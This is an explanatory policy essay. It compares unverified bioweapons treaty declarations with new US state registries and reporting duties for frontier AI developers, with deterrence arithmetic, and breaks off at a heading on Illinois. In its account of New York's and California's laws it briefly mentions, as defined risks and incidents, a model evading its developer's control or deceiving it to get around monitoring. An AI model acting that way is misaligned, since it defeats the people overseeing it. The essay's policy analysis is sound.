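# What Bioweapons Declarations Imply for Registries of Frontier AI Developers

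## The bioweapons declarations and the new registries of AI developers

A declaration is a statement that a state or company makes about its own activities, in a set form, to an authority or to its peers. Since 1987, governments have exchanged declarations about their biological laboratories under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons and has no inspectors. Governments are now starting to collect declarations from the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and to use them to build registries, which are official lists of developers or models. In both cases, the party that fills in the form knows the most about the activity and may have the most to hide. The bioweapons declarations have run for almost forty years, long enough to show what a government can learn from such forms when nobody checks them.

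### What the treaty bans

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its 189 parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins for hostile purposes, and to destroy or convert to peaceful use any such weapons they already have.

The treaty's negotiators defined the ban by purpose instead of listing forbidden germs, an approach specialists call the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie, an analyst who reports on the treaty's meetings, set out the rule in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026): the treaty prohibits all relevant material unless a party holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include vaccine research and defence against germ attack. A laboratory may therefore hold a flask of anthrax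 bacteria to test vaccines but not to fill bombs. Quantity matters because it is evidence of purpose, and a tonne is far more than the few grams that suit a vaccine trial. The rule also covers pathogens that nobody has yet discovered.

The drawback is that a list of facilities is hard to interpret. Suppose a state declares a plant with large fermenters (the steel tanks in which bacteria grow), a high-containment laboratory and a staff of microbiologists. The plant could belong to a vaccine manufacturer, a biodefence programme, or a weapons programme that uses a vaccine business as cover. Judging compliance may then depend on a subjective reading of intent, as Tucker pointed out around 2002 in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*. Nerve agents such as sarin are easier to police, because they have no legitimate use and an army needs tons of them.

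A visit might not show whether a plant has made weapons either. Tucker noted that continuous fermentation can turn a seed culture into a militarily significant quantity within days, and that modern plants flush their tanks and pipes with hot water and germ-killing chemicals, which could remove every trace in a few hours. A list of plants still has some value because it tells other governments where to watch and lets them ask why a plant of a declarable kind is missing.

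The BWC has no inspectors partly because of these technical difficulties and partly because of politics. When governments negotiated the treaty around 1970, the Soviet Union opposed inspection on its territory, and Western governments that doubted the military value of germ weapons were willing to accept a ban without it. The treaty instead lets a party that suspects another of a violation complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Tucker called this option ineffective. In 1979, four years after the treaty came into force, anthrax leaked from a Soviet bioweapons plant in Sverdlovsk and caused a serious outbreak.

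Specialists disagree about how much harm the lack of inspectors has done. Tucker counted roughly a dozen countries that possessed or sought biological weapons when he wrote, up from five in 1975, and some of them were parties to the treaty. Guthrie was more positive in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), writing that the treaty had a major part in keeping the weapons from becoming as widespread as many commentators had feared. Both were judging the ban as a whole, not the declarations, which began more than a decade later. The quality of a government's declarations was also not a reliable sign of whether it respected the ban.

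### How the declarations began

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. At the second review conference, in September 1986, they agreed to exchange information each year to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to encourage cooperation in peaceful biology. These exchanges, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), at first covered high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, among other subjects. In 1991 the parties added biodefence programmes, past weapons work and vaccine plants.

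The conference left the practical details to a meeting of experts from 39 parties, held in Geneva from 31 March to 15 April 1987. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), the experts drew up standard forms and set 15 October 1987 as the deadline for the first exchange. Later declarations were due by 15 April each year and had to cover the previous calendar year.

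The experts also decided that United Nations officials would promptly forward each declaration, as received, to all the other parties. Nobody was assigned to check whether the declarations were true. It was also unclear who would pay for the system, since the United Nations declined to use its regular budget and the parties did not explicitly commit to covering the costs.

Since 2007 a small United Nations office, the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), has received and distributed the declarations. It sends reminders, helps states that struggle with the forms, and reports how many have filed, but it has no mandate to judge what they wrote. The duty to file is also weaker than the duties in the treaty, because it comes from the conference's final declaration and binds governments only politically. A party that sends nothing faces no legal penalty.

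As their name suggests, the confidence-building measures were meant to help well-behaved governments reassure one another. That is a more modest aim than catching cheats, which takes verification, meaning the testing of declarations against evidence that the declarer does not control. From 1995 the parties negotiated a legally binding Protocol that would have added mandatory declarations, visits and investigations, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

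Nothing has replaced it. In February 2026, CBW Events reported, delegates broadly agreed that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up a working group on compliance and verification. They could not agree which of the treaty's articles verification should cover.

### Why governments want to know who trains large models

The AI registries address a different kind of danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train a foundation model on a broad range of data, and people can then adapt it to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous models include one that helps a non-expert make a biological weapon and one that gives its user an exceptional ability to carry out cyberattacks.

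The word "could" matters in this definition because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, and the range of possible tasks is too wide to test in full afterwards. A regulator who waits for proof of danger may therefore not get it until the model is in use.

Regulators need a marker they can apply earlier, and they usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anderljung and colleagues cited an estimate that 10²⁶ FLOP would exceed the training compute of perhaps every model that existed in 2023. A developer knows roughly how much computation it plans to buy before training starts, so the figure can serve as a trigger, the condition that makes a facility, developer or model declarable. A laboratory's safety level serves as a trigger in the CBMs. Both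 triggers are crude. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that better data or algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less computation, and that their proposed definition was too imprecise for a statute.

Governments also had a simpler reason for wanting a list. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) observed in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to tell them, and that companies could only guess what their rivals were building. Governments that first learn of a model when it launches may learn of it too late. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on several public websites.

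The problem of purpose appears here too. The same model can write a company's internal memos or a propagandist's leaflets, and nothing in the training process shows which it will be used for. But unlike a government that hides a bioweapons programme, an AI developer can make a false declaration without lying. It may report everything it knows about a model and still omit a dangerous ability that it has not found yet. Users have repeatedly drawn skills out of models that the developers did not expect. Penalties for lying will not prevent these honest errors.

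### From the 2023 proposals to the New York portal

Hadfield and two colleagues published the plainest version of the registry idea in July 2023. They wanted each country to register every large generative model above a threshold set at or slightly above the abilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The law would require developers to disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities in confidence, but not to hand over the model itself. In the United States, a secure office in an existing department, such as Commerce or Energy, could run the registry at first. The European Union's draft AI Act at the time would have put details of such models in a public database, but they preferred confidentiality to protect commercial information.

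They also proposed making it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, so that customers would ask developers for proof of registration. They conceded that most developers who registered would mean no harm, but argued that a registry would still help separate scrupulous developers from others, because anyone who evaded so light a duty would deserve a closer look.

This argument depends on somebody noticing the evasion. A registry lists only the developers that registered, so the name of a missing one has to come from elsewhere. Customers could supply it if the developer sells access to its model, but not if it keeps the model for its own use. Anderljung and colleagues raised that possibility when they discussed whether to license development as well as release. Their 2023 paper, whose many authors included Hadfield, treated registration and reporting as one part of a larger system,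 alongside safety standards and the means to enforce them.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and US states took the lead. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026. Laws of this type define a frontier developer as a company that trains models above a set threshold of computation. A large frontier developer also exceeds a revenue threshold, which New York sets at $500 million a year. On 10 November New York opened an online portal where large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported.

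### Three kinds of registry

People use the word "registry" for schemes that ask very different things of a developer.

An identity list records who the developers are and how to reach them. New York's registration duty creates such a list. The section of state law that sets out the duty, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a company to give its names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and requires the responsible office to publish the list of companies that have filed. Other sections of the law require more.

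An activity declaration describes what the declarer is doing. The CBMs are activity declarations, and so are the model descriptions that Hadfield and colleagues proposed. Their plan included substantial penalties for deceptive filings but no way to detect them.

Checked declarations add verification, and the failed Protocol would have moved the BWC partway toward them. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which Anderljung and colleagues cited as a precedent, is a working example in biology within one country. It requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain highly dangerous germs and toxins in the United States to register with the government, undergo security assessments and submit to inspections.

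Whether a scheme is voluntary or mandatory does not determine how much its filings reveal. New York compels companies to file an identity list, while the BWC parties file far more revealing documents under an obligation nobody enforces.

Whether a registry based on self-declaration, voluntary or mandatory, would give a government usable information depends partly on correctness (whether what developers declare is true) and completeness (whether they declare everything they should). It also depends on what the government wants to do. An identity list with current phone numbers is enough for an official who needs to call a company during an emergency, but an official who must decide whether a training run is safe needs at least an activity declaration and some grounds for believing it.

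The record of bioweapons declarations does not apply directly to AI companies. A state that files a CBM reports to its equals, who cannot fine it or search its offices. A company reports to a government that can give itself the power to do both, so a legal registry might obtain better answers than the BWC has. But the parties to the BWC can check a declaration against satellite images and intelligence, while a new state regulator has much less to compare it with.

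## What a declaration shows when nobody checks it

Before a government designs a registry of AI developers, it has to decide what the registry is for. It may want to know whom to call in an emergency, to have a written baseline that inspectors can test later, to get companies or its own departments to take stock of what they are doing, or to detect forbidden or dangerous activity. An unchecked declaration suits some of these uses much better than others, because some depend more on the honesty of whoever fills in the form.

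### Four uses for one form

Contact details are the easiest information to get right. A developer gains little by giving a false number, and an official can check it by calling. The main risk is that nobody updates the list when people change jobs.

A declaration can also give later inspectors a baseline, though this benefit takes longer to appear. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how an outside body could check large AI projects, puts declarations before any inspection. Organisations that own or use thousands of advanced chips would declare their computing clusters and what they ran on them, and the outside body would then test whether the declarations were correct and complete. Without a declaration, an inspector in a data centre would have no account to compare the machines with. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification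 under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes a similar order for biology, starting from reports that governments already file for other purposes.

A declaration that nobody checks this year can become useful in five years if it contains facts that an inspector could check, such as dates, addresses and numbers of chips. An inspector could not test a general assurance that a company develops AI responsibly.

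Compiling a declaration mainly helps the party that files it. A government preparing its bioweapons declaration has to ask ministries and universities which laboratories they run, and may learn of some it had overlooked. A frontier developer probably learns less from declaring its largest training runs, because it already had to obtain the chips and money for them. It might learn more from a question about safety work, if no one at the company can say who tested its latest model for the ability to help make a weapon.

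Detecting breaches is the hardest use of declarations, though some can be detected without a confession. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes false declarations from honest ones that reveal a breach, as when a company declares a deployment and hopes nobody notices that it lacked a required approval. Officials who read the forms could catch that company, but they would not catch one that omitted the deployment.

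Existing registries reflect different purposes. China requires providers of certain algorithms to file basic details and a self-assessment, chiefly so that the authorities can manage generative AI's effect on public opinion, according to *AI Model Registries* (2024). *AI Model Registries* also found that the schemes then emerging in China, the United States and the European Union did not yet give governments adequate insight into the capabilities, computation or security of frontier models. This is a serious fault if a registry is meant for detection, but it matters little if the registry is only a contact list.

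### What "nothing to declare" is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much a government can infer from a declaration it doesn't check. Suppose 1,000 developers file declarations, and 100 of them have a project they should declare but would prefer to hide. The other 900 have no such project and truthfully write "nothing to declare".

If all 100 developers with hidden projects lie, the government receives 1,000 identical forms, of which 100 are false. After the government reads a given developer's form, its estimate of the chance that the developer has a hidden project stays at 10%, because honest and dishonest developers give the same answer.

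Now suppose that 40 of the 100 hiders declare their projects. The government receives 960 forms with "nothing to declare", and 60 of them are false. The chance that a developer who filed one of these forms is hiding a project falls to 60 in 960, or about 6.3%. The government also learns of 40 projects that it might not have known about, which is probably more useful than the modest reassurance about the other developers.

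If 100 of 1,000 developers are hiding a project and all 100 lie about it, an audit of all 1,000 that finds half of the hidden projects exposes 50 developers. Of the 950 that pass, 50 are still hiding a project, so a developer that passes has about a 5.3% chance of being one of them.

| What happens | Hiders among developers not exposed | Chance that one of these is hiding a project |
|---|---|---|
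| Every hider lies, no audit | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| 40% of hiders own up, no audit | 60 of 960 | 6.3% |
| Every hider lies, audit finds half | 50 of 950 | 5.3% |
| 40% own up, audit finds half of the rest | 30 of 930 | 3.2% |

If *h* is the share of developers with a project to hide, and *m* is the share of those that neither admit it nor get caught, the chance that an apparently clean developer is hiding a project is *hm* / (*hm* + 1 − *h*). To reduce that chance from 10% to 1% by audit alone, auditors would have to find about 91% of hidden projects. The 3.2% in the table is probably too low, because the developers that still lie when others admit their projects may also be the best at hiding them.

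Without an audit, what a declaration shows depends on the share that own up, and there is little evidence on that share. *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024) is based on interviews with 53 specialists, most of them from delegations to the treaty's meetings. Interviewees thought governments unlikely to declare anything incriminating, or anything that others could not already find out. For bioweapons, then, the realistic case is close to the top row of the table.

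*Perceptions, Intentions, and Cheating* reports contrary evidence from a laboratory experiment, where having to announce possibly dishonest actions in advance could deter people from taking them. The effect came from people who cared about seeing themselves as honest, and the results best fitted a mixture of honest people and people who cheated as much as they could. An executive who has to sign a statement about next year's training runs might feel some of the same pressure to be honest, but government officials running a secret weapons programme have presumably already overcome it.

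A better reason to expect more candour from AI developers is that a company declaring a large training run usually admits to something lawful, whereas a state declaring a bioweapons programme confesses to breaking the treaty. The company has weaker motives for hiding the run, such as keeping a plan from competitors or avoiding paperwork, and a confidential registry would remove some of them. This reason no longer holds once the form covers illegal conduct.

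### When hiding pays

Penalties and checks can raise the share of hiders that own up. A developer that considers only money will compare what it gains by hiding a project with what it expects to lose. The expected loss is the chance that the government checks, multiplied by the chance that the check succeeds, multiplied by the penalty. Hiding pays when

gain > chance of a check × chance that the check succeeds × penalty.

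Suppose a company would gain $20 million by hiding a project. The government checks one developer in five each year, and a check finds a hidden project half the time, so the company has a 10% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million for the company to expect to lose money by hiding the project. If the government never checks and has no other way of finding out, the chance of being caught is zero, and no penalty is large enough to change that expectation.

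If a company that is caught also loses its $20 million gain, for example because a regulator makes it withdraw the model, the penalty needs to reach only $180 million. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) sets out this version of the calculation for AI systems that submit reports to an auditor. The paper also counts the effort of composing each report, so a lie that takes more work than the truth is easier to deter. It argues that partial, random checks can be enough, especially if the checker refuses any proposal it cannot verify.

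Better checks can reduce the need for very large fines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit, and about 69% over three yearly audits. With a 32% chance of detection each year, the penalty needed to offset the hypothetical $20 million gain falls from $200 million to $62.5 million.

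In the simple formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still recommends working on detection first, and its own formula may explain why. A company that is caught can face losses beyond the fine, such as lost customers. A higher chance of detection increases all of these expected losses, while a higher fine increases only one.

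Deterrence can fail for two reasons. First, a developer will hide its work where it is least likely to be caught, so the chance of detection that matters is the lowest one available. Careful audits of declared data centres will do little to deter a company that can rent chips the government does not know about. Second, the gain from cheating may be too large for any believable penalty to outweigh. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, and concedes that it makes sense only if neither expects a small lead to bring a lasting monopoly. A state that expected such a monopoly would have little to fear from being found out afterwards.

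The penalty for states is also vague. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers would face only minor material consequences for breaking such an agreement, and that their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations.

### The lesson AI researchers have drawn from the BWC

Most AI governance papers that mention the bioweapons treaty use it as a warning. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and exports of military technology. Its main example of failure was Biopreparat, a secret Soviet programme that ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. Wasil and colleagues blamed the treaty's lack of verification and reliance on self-reporting for the failure to detect the programme, and concluded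 that an international AI agreement would need strong powers to inspect and monitor.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, reach a similar view about military AI. They attribute the BWC's trouble to the mixture of governments and private firms, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most biological work. They expect software to be harder still because it is intangible and changes quickly, and they warn that agreements without credible verification may bring limited security benefits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats inspections of data centres as a long-term goal and notes that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against the BWC Protocol to protect its trade secrets.

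The BWC has no mechanisms for third-party verification, although *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, lists it with the chemical and nuclear treaties as having them. Anyone who designs an AI registry believing that the BWC has such mechanisms will expect too much of the declarations.

The strongest version of the warning is that self-reporting without inspection is worthless. The top row of the table supports this for the case where every hider lies and none is ever caught. The Soviet case supports it less well than Wasil and colleagues suggest. Biopreparat started fourteen years before the first exchange of declarations, and the forms did not cover biodefence programmes or past weapons work until 1991, so for most of the programme's life the Soviet Union had no declaration to falsify. The programme's history is strong evidence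 that a ban without inspectors can fail, but much weaker evidence about what declarations add to such a ban.

Iran, another of their cases, complicates the comparison because an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, even though the country was subject to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. The inspectors then went in and found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council later imposed sanctions. Biopreparat also first came to light through people outside the official system, after Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992. Iran's rivals, however, had inspectors who could follow up the disclosure and a body they could report to.

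### What a false declaration makes possible later

These cases suggest that declarations can be useful even when nobody checks them, because a false declaration can create an offence that is easier to prove than the activity it conceals. The BWC bans biological work according to its purpose, so an accuser has to show what a government meant to do with its fermenters. To show that a declaration was false, the accuser only has to prove that a laboratory existed and that the government should have declared it but didn't. A photograph or a credible witness might be enough.

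The same applies to AI. A prosecutor might struggle to persuade a court that a model was unreasonably dangerous. It would be simpler to show that the developer's declaration was false, using the signed form that reported no training runs above the legal threshold and a cloud provider's invoice for one. The invoice might turn up years later in a lawsuit between the company and a former partner.

The risk of a leak can also deter cheating. Suppose a registry has no auditors, but an insider or outsider has a 5% chance each year of exposing a hidden project. Over ten years the chance of exposure reaches about 40%, and a penalty above $50 million would then outweigh the hypothetical $20 million gain. This assumes that the company can still be punished after ten years, and that its managers care about a penalty that may arrive after they have left. NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative), a US security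 organisation, described a similar hope for the BWC Protocol, that it would deter cheating partly by making deception more complicated.

Intelligence agencies can do some of this checking for governments. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that states' own monitoring is crucial to limiting how far others can get away with incomplete or inaccurate declarations. Such monitoring can reveal in broad terms what a country is investing in chips and power, and sometimes more sensitive facts. But the paper argues that spying is unlikely to give reliable, continuous knowledge of what computers in a rival's data centres are doing. Daley argues that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is easier to monitor than biotechnology because it is a large industrial installation, but that finding the cluster does not show whether it is running a commercial product, a military programme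 or something else. Outside evidence is therefore more likely to expose an undeclared data centre than a false account of the work inside a declared one.

To detect that second kind of lie, a government needs information from people who know the project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists whistleblower programmes among the few methods that can help with every part of verification, but says they are likely to be less dependable against small deployments, which need few staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes asylum for informants, citing a 1949 US law that let the government admit up to a hundred defectors a year with their families. Employees of companies in democracies may well need protection from dismissal, though they rarely need asylum.

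The reply has two weak points. First, it requires a law that makes a false filing an offence, which the BWC's politically binding declarations lack. Second, exposure may come too late. Daley observes that detecting a forbidden training run after somebody has copied the finished model gives information but no warning. A bioweapons declaration covers the previous calendar year, so even an honest one would have the same fault. Requiring developers to declare a training run before it starts would give informants a chance to object while officials could still act.

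### How diplomats value the bioweapons declarations

*Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (Guthrie, CBW Events, 2025) reports broad agreement that the confidence-building measures (CBMs) contain too little detail to assess whether a party is complying. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that each government has relied on its own resources to make that judgment.

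*BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* concluded that the declarations had made no meaningful difference to confidence in compliance, though its interviewees generally thought that the declarations helped with their intended purpose, despite major obstacles. Few governments study the declarations closely, and those that do may read only the ones from neighbours or from states they already suspect. A few delegations had asked a government about its declaration. Several others liked the idea of a process for validating the data but worried that it would look like an accusation.

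A form too thin to judge compliance can still reduce suspicion, because some suspicion falls on innocent activity. A satellite photograph of a new high-containment building looks less alarming if the government has already declared the building, named its funders and listed the research its staff have published. A weapons programme could invent such details, but other governments can compare each of them with what they know. A bare "nothing to declare" gives them no details to compare, which is why the arithmetic above is so unfavourable.

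The most consistent praise was for the domestic benefits of preparing a declaration. Many delegations told the interviewers that gathering the information helped them understand their own biological research, find the right contacts and notice gaps in their laws. Guthrie likewise described the work as a check on whether a government knows about all the relevant activities under its control, and as a reason for ministries to talk when they normally would not. These are participants' own accounts, and the sample may overrepresent enthusiasts, because the researchers approached people and offices in 87 countries and interviewed people from 24.

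A government learns about itself by filling in its BWC declaration. An AI registry would only partly provide this benefit, because companies would fill in the forms and gain most of the self-knowledge. To get the same benefit, a government would have to declare the models that its own laboratories and armed forces train.

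## What AI developers already have to declare

The American state laws on advanced AI require declarations only from companies and other private bodies, so they leave out the models that governments train for themselves. New York and Illinois define a developer as a person, a company or another nongovernmental organisation. Those two states and California also exclude the federal government's lawful activity from the risks their laws address.

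What AI developers have to declare depends on where they operate. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union (EU) and China have their own schemes. The US federal government created a reporting duty in 2023, but it no longer exists.

### Who has to file in the three states

The three states use almost the same definitions. In New York's version, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* reproduces, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other further training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so the duties can begin before the model exists. The $500 million revenue test for a large frontier developer covers the previous calendar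 year and includes its affiliates' revenues.

All three laws cover catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Mass job losses would not meet this definition.

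### New York's identity filing

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, which is part of the Act, creates the registry. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part. Large frontier developers must also pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law.

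The text published by the New York State Senate lists what the statement must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its owners;
- the names and contact details of a first, second and third point of contact, to receive inquiries from the state and other government bodies.

The rule on owners depends on whether the company is publicly traded. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only those who own at least half of the developer. Few large public companies have a majority shareholder, so some may have nobody to name.

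Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information changes materially. The law does not define a material change. If a new emergency contact does not count as one, the phone numbers could be almost two years out of date when an official needs them.

The responsible office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The section does not specify whether the published list will include their owners.

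None of the required items concerns models, training runs, computing power or safety. A company with one frontier model would fill in the same fields as a company with ten. The published list will still reveal that each company has at least started to train a model above the threshold, because the duty applies only to companies that have. Competitors of a developer that works in secret could learn this from the list.

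New York may be able to ask developers for more information without passing another law. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can also make rules. In doing so, it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). If the office asked about training runs, developers would have to declare their activities as well as their identities.

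A company that files late or leaves false information uncorrected faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any payments it owes. Under another part of the law, the attorney general can sue large frontier developers for violations such as missing reports and misleading safety claims, with penalties of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Chip Dispatch's report on the registration portal cites a $1 million fine for a single violation, a figure that comes from this part of the law.

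The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, opened the portal on 10 November 2026. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, had reported the office's first full-time appointment only in September. On 17 November the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act but was still hiring for it. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and state capital funding, will help DIGIT review companies' safety documents. A small staff can keep a list of names, but reviewing the other reports New York requires takes people who can judge technical claims.

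### The RAISE Act's other reports

Those duties also start on 1 January 2027. They produce four kinds of document, two public and two confidential.

The first public document is a frontier AI framework, which sets out how a large frontier developer manages catastrophic risk. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

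Each company writes its own framework, which mostly describes procedures. The law requires companies to follow what they publish, so an investigator has specific commitments to check. This requirement may also encourage cautious lawyers to promise as little as they can.

The second is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A company can meet the requirement with the "model card" or "system card" that many developers already publish with a new model.

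The report does not have to state how much computation the company used, although the whole law depends on that number. It also does not have to describe the training data or the size of the model, both of which Hadfield and colleagues wanted in their national registry. An official checking whether a company had correctly placed a model below the threshold would have no computation figure to check.

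Companies may redact trade secrets and material whose release could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Investigators could later use the stored copy as a baseline.

The confidential documents go to DIGIT. These include critical safety incident reports, which every frontier developer must file within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires DIGIT's form to cover the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the company's own use of the model.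 Members of the public can also submit reports.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Tampering with model weights or stealing them counts only if someone is killed or injured as a result. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer decides whether the increase was material.

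The other confidential document is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large frontier developer's internal use of its models. The developer must send it to the office every three months or on another schedule they agree on. If the developer never releases a model, this summary may be the only filing about that model that the state receives, because transparency reports are due only on deployment, which the law defines as making a model available to outsiders.

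Because the requirement covers "any" assessment, the office cannot tell whether a company that sends nothing for a quarter made no assessment or failed to report one. The company's published framework has to describe how it assesses internal risks, so officials could check whether it called for an assessment that quarter. Requiring companies to state that they made no assessment would be clearer.

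Both kinds of confidential report are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, but the office may pass them to other government bodies. From 2028 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed.

### California has reports but no register

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the model for much of this. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird. It is the only one of the three state laws whose filing duties already apply to companies.

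The California act in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) requires the same four kinds of document as New York's law. Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York, but the same 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger. They send these reports and their internal-use summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through the portal described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. A developer can set its own reasonable schedule for the summaries by notifying Cal OES in writing, whereas New York's office has to agree to the schedule.

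SB 53 doesn't require developers to file a statement identifying themselves, so California receives reports about what companies do but keeps no official list of the companies that should be sending them. Officials can read the frameworks that developers publish and can easily name the best-known developers, but they would find it harder to notice a less prominent company that crossed both thresholds and published nothing. New York's list won't reveal such a company by itself either, but once a company has registered, DIGIT can check whether its later reports arrive.

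The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It made the documents compulsory because it concluded that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". These findings are partly advocacy, since the legislature was justifying its own bill. SB 53 standardises the list of topics more than the answers, because each company still chooses its own danger thresholds and methods of assessment.

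A frontier developer commits a separate offence if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also commits one if it misstates whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The exemption protects a company that honestly overlooked a dangerous ability, and it requires a prosecutor to investigate what the company knew.

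California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty section covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, though the section sets no penalty for failing to do so.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

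More of the law takes effect in January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services begins annual anonymised reports on incidents, and the attorney general begins the same for reports from employees. The California Department of Technology is due to make its first yearly recommendations on who should count as a frontier developer by the same date, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department has to consider whether outsiders could verify that a company meets the definition. The current threshold is hard for outsiders to verify because developers hold the records of their own training runs.

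### Illinois adds a second register and an audit

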